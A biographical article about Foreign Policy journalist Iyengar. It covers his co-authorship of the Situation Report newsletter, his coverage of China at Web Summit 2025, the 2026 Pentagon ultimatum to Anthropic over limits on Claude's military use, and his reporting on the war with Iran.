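By mid-2024, technology was only part of Iyengar's work. His staff page lists 15 articles from about April to July of that year. Judging by their photographs, at least three were about technology, with subjects including DEF CON, TSMC and the Hill and Valley Forum. Most of the other photographs show politicians or scenes from the main diplomatic news, including the war in Ukraine and the first Biden–Trump debate. He was already covering many of the same subjects as Situation Report, the magazine's national security newsletter, which he officially began co-writing in 2025.

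## The Situation Report newsletter and Iyengar's role in 2025 and 2026

Situation Report, Foreign Policy's national security newsletter, comes out weekly, usually on a Thursday. An edition opens with a joke and a list of what it covers, followed by the main story in short labelled sections. The magazine also has newsletters on single countries and regions, such as China Brief, while Situation Report covers American defence and diplomacy around the world.

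Iyengar's work on Situation Report began with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, ministers and military officers in Germany. On 11 February 2025, he posted on Bluesky that he was going to his first Munich conference to "co-anchor" the newsletter with a colleague. Three days later, he posted that US Vice President JD Vance had arrived at the conference hotel and was due to meet Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. On 17 April, Iyengar announced that he was now the newsletter's "official co-author" with John Haltiwanger, another Foreign Policy journalist.

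### A wider beat

Iyengar covered more defence and diplomacy for the newsletter, although his Bluesky profile still described him in late 2025 as covering "(mostly) technology". While at the NATO summit in June 2025, he posted that a surprising amount of a journalist's job was "waiting around". In September he posted about the UN General Assembly, including Donald Trump's complaint that all he had got from the UN was a broken escalator and a broken teleprompter.

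Sometimes a technology event gave him material for the newsletter. In September 2025 the Trump administration had just begun calling the Department of Defense the Department of War. At a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 9 September, Iyengar noticed that the programme used the new name for most of the Pentagon's speakers. One of them said "DoD" out of habit before switching to "Department of War", and the audience chuckled at every mention. Iyengar and Haltiwanger wrote about the confusion in the 11 September edition.

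The newsletter also covered technology. The edition of 3 April 2025, two weeks before Iyengar officially became co-author, covered the future of TikTok, the video app whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, was under American pressure to sell its US business. The next day, Iyengar posted ByteDance's statement that there was no agreement yet and that any deal would need China's approval.

It is hard to tell from a shared newsletter who reported what. On 30 October 2025, Iyengar wrote that he had published five bylines that week but was proudest of a subheading he wrote for Haltiwanger's explanation of a Trump directive on nuclear testing, in that day's Situation Report. Haltiwanger did the reporting for that item, but Iyengar may have done it for others.

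Iyengar's Bluesky posts mostly pass on what officials and executives said, without comment. When he does give an opinion, it is usually brief and often a joke. In March 2025 he linked to an announcement from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. He had ridden in one in San Francisco and then lived in Washington for two years, and he thought the combination of driverless taxis and Washington was "highly unlikely to end well for anyone involved".

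He was more serious in May, when he wrote that Trump's crackdown on international students would hurt India disproportionately and cost the American economy $44 billion. He based the figure on the previous year's numbers. It seems to be international students' total annual contribution, which the United States would lose only if all of them stayed away.

### Chinese companies at Web Summit

Iyengar kept writing about technology outside the newsletter. In November 2025 he covered China's presence at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon that drew more than 70,000 visitors. AFP's *US-China tensions weigh on Lisbon's Web Summit* (2025) described the event as overshadowed by global disputes over advanced hardware, software and the resources needed to make them.

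Web Summit included a China Summit for the first time, with its own stage and theme day. China Daily (2025) listed Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the robot maker Unitree among the companies there and said Chinese companies had never before appeared at the conference as a group. The most popular exhibit was a Unitree humanoid robot. Xinhua's *Chinese robotics steals spotlight at Web Summit in Lisbon* (2025) describes a crowd several people deep watching it shake hands, bow, punch the air and dance. Paddy Cosgrave, who runs the conference, said in his opening speech that the most advanced humanoid robots on show came from China, not Europe or the United States.

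The Chinese government took part as well. A photograph in Lusa's *Web Summit Lisbon 2025* (2025) shows an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, at the China Summit. A commerce ministry official told China Daily that the companies had come looking for "mutually beneficial cooperation". The conference suited Iyengar's beat because he had covered American efforts to keep advanced technology from China, and Chinese companies were there to find partners and customers in Europe with their government's support.

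It is less certain how well China did in Lisbon. Xinhua and China Daily are state media, and Cosgrave's business depends on exhibitors. A dance shows that a robot can balance and move well, but not that it can do useful work. American companies were also active, with Microsoft announcing a $10 billion AI data centre in Portugal that week.

Foreign Policy's coverage became part of the publicity. EHangzhou's *Chinese humanoid robots steal show at Portugal's global Web Summit* (2025), published on a Hangzhou government website, cited the magazine, Radio France Internationale and the Portuguese newspaper Publico as highlighting the strong Chinese presence. Unitree and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, and an American magazine's praise was more useful to the city than Xinhua's.

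### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the newsletter led with a dispute between the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic. The US military was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the Pentagon and gave him until Friday to agree.

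Foreign Policy's *The Pentagon and Anthropic’s High-Stakes Game of Chicken* (2026) was that week's edition of Situation Report. It came out while both sides were waiting, in its words, "to see who will blink first". It drew on conversations with several people familiar with the meeting and its aftermath. A senior Pentagon official gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m. on Friday and said Anthropic could "get on board or not". If the company refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the Defense Production Act or label it a supply chain risk.

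The official's quotations also appear in *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*, a news story on the same meeting. In that story, the Pentagon would both invoke the act and apply the label, while Situation Report presented these as alternatives. Officials had also warned that they might simply cancel Anthropic's contract, according to Fortune (2026).

The newsletter's more valuable information was that the Pentagon appeared to be leaning toward the label. Its sources proved more accurate than Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, which predicted that the Pentagon would most likely use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply.

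#### The two threats

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make private companies accept particular contracts and prioritize them when national defence requires it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government used the act to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. The government had rarely used the act so openly against a company's wishes.

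Under the act, the government could have demanded the existing Claude on new contract terms, or it could have tried to make Anthropic build a version without safeguards, as a senior defence official described to Axios. In the second case, Anthropic could have argued in court that the act did not cover a product it did not sell. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on which demand the government was making, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side.

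A supply chain risk is a supplier that the government thinks might sabotage or compromise what it buys. Situation Report said that the label was typically used for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, and that it would force any company working with the US military to stop using Anthropic's products. The ban the courts later considered was narrower. It covered contractors' use of Anthropic's products for Defense Department work, not their unrelated business.

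The newsletter noted that one threat would force Anthropic to accept the military's use of Claude, while the other would do the opposite. As part of his defence, Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

#### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses something it has bought. Hegseth compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which makes missiles but does not tell the government whom it may fire them at. A Pentagon official told Semafor that commanders could not run operations "by exception" and that the department had to obey US law whatever Anthropic's policy was. Senior officials also portrayed Anthropic as a difficult supplier, telling the New York Times that it first presented them with 25 pages of restrictions,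 which months of talks had reduced to two. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that story as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

Officials also asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile launched at the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, found that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of that conversation, so the exchange is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have refused.

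Amodei's answer was partly technical. He wrote that the two uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely or reliably do". Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon doesn't address this, because a missile maker can say much more precisely what its product will do. But reliability is a better argument against autonomous weapons than against surveillance, because an AI model could be quite good at surveillance. The objection would then be about civil liberties, and the Pentagon could reply that Congress and the courts should settle that.

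The two sides disagreed less about the uses than the ultimatum suggested. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had "no interest" in either of them, according to CFR, a New York think tank. The dispute was mainly over whether the Pentagon had to promise Anthropic that it would avoid them. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, blamed a lack of trust on both sides. Anthropic did not trust the Pentagon always to use Claude appropriately, while the Pentagon worried that Anthropic would not allow every use it might need.

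Amodei refused the terms, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the label. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen called this step unprecedented against an American company. A federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

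### The war with Iran

The same February edition had two items on Iran. One covered nuclear talks that the United States was holding under threat of military action. In the other, a former NATO commander discussed the risk that a limited operation would grow. The United States attacked Iran within days. The operation depended heavily on Anthropic's technology, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. This connected the edition's Iran coverage to its lead story. By August, Pentagon officials said they had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and had suggested targets for airstrikes in Iran.

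By late March, Iyengar was writing about the war itself. QOSHE, a site that collects articles by columnist, lists the Situation Report edition *Will Trump Put Boots on the Ground in Iran?* under his name. It probably came out on 26 March 2026. Its subject, American military strategy, had no obvious connection with technology. The edition still opened in the newsletter's usual manner, with a joke at Haltiwanger's expense.

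### Staff writer or senior correspondent

Iyengar's current title is uncertain. In June 2026, Concordia listed him as "Senior Correspondent, Foreign Policy", but its biography below that title described him as a staff writer. Foreign Policy's staff page listed him as "Staff Writer" in July 2024, with a biography almost identical to Concordia's but describing him as a reporter. His Bluesky profile still listed him as "Staff Writer" in November 2025.

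Most likely, the magazine promoted him between November 2025 and June 2026, and Concordia updated the heading but kept an older biography. No Foreign Policy page confirms this, and Concordia may have got the title wrong, so staff writer is the better-documented title. His latest confirmed byline is the March edition on Iran, though Concordia's entry indicates that he was still at the magazine in June.
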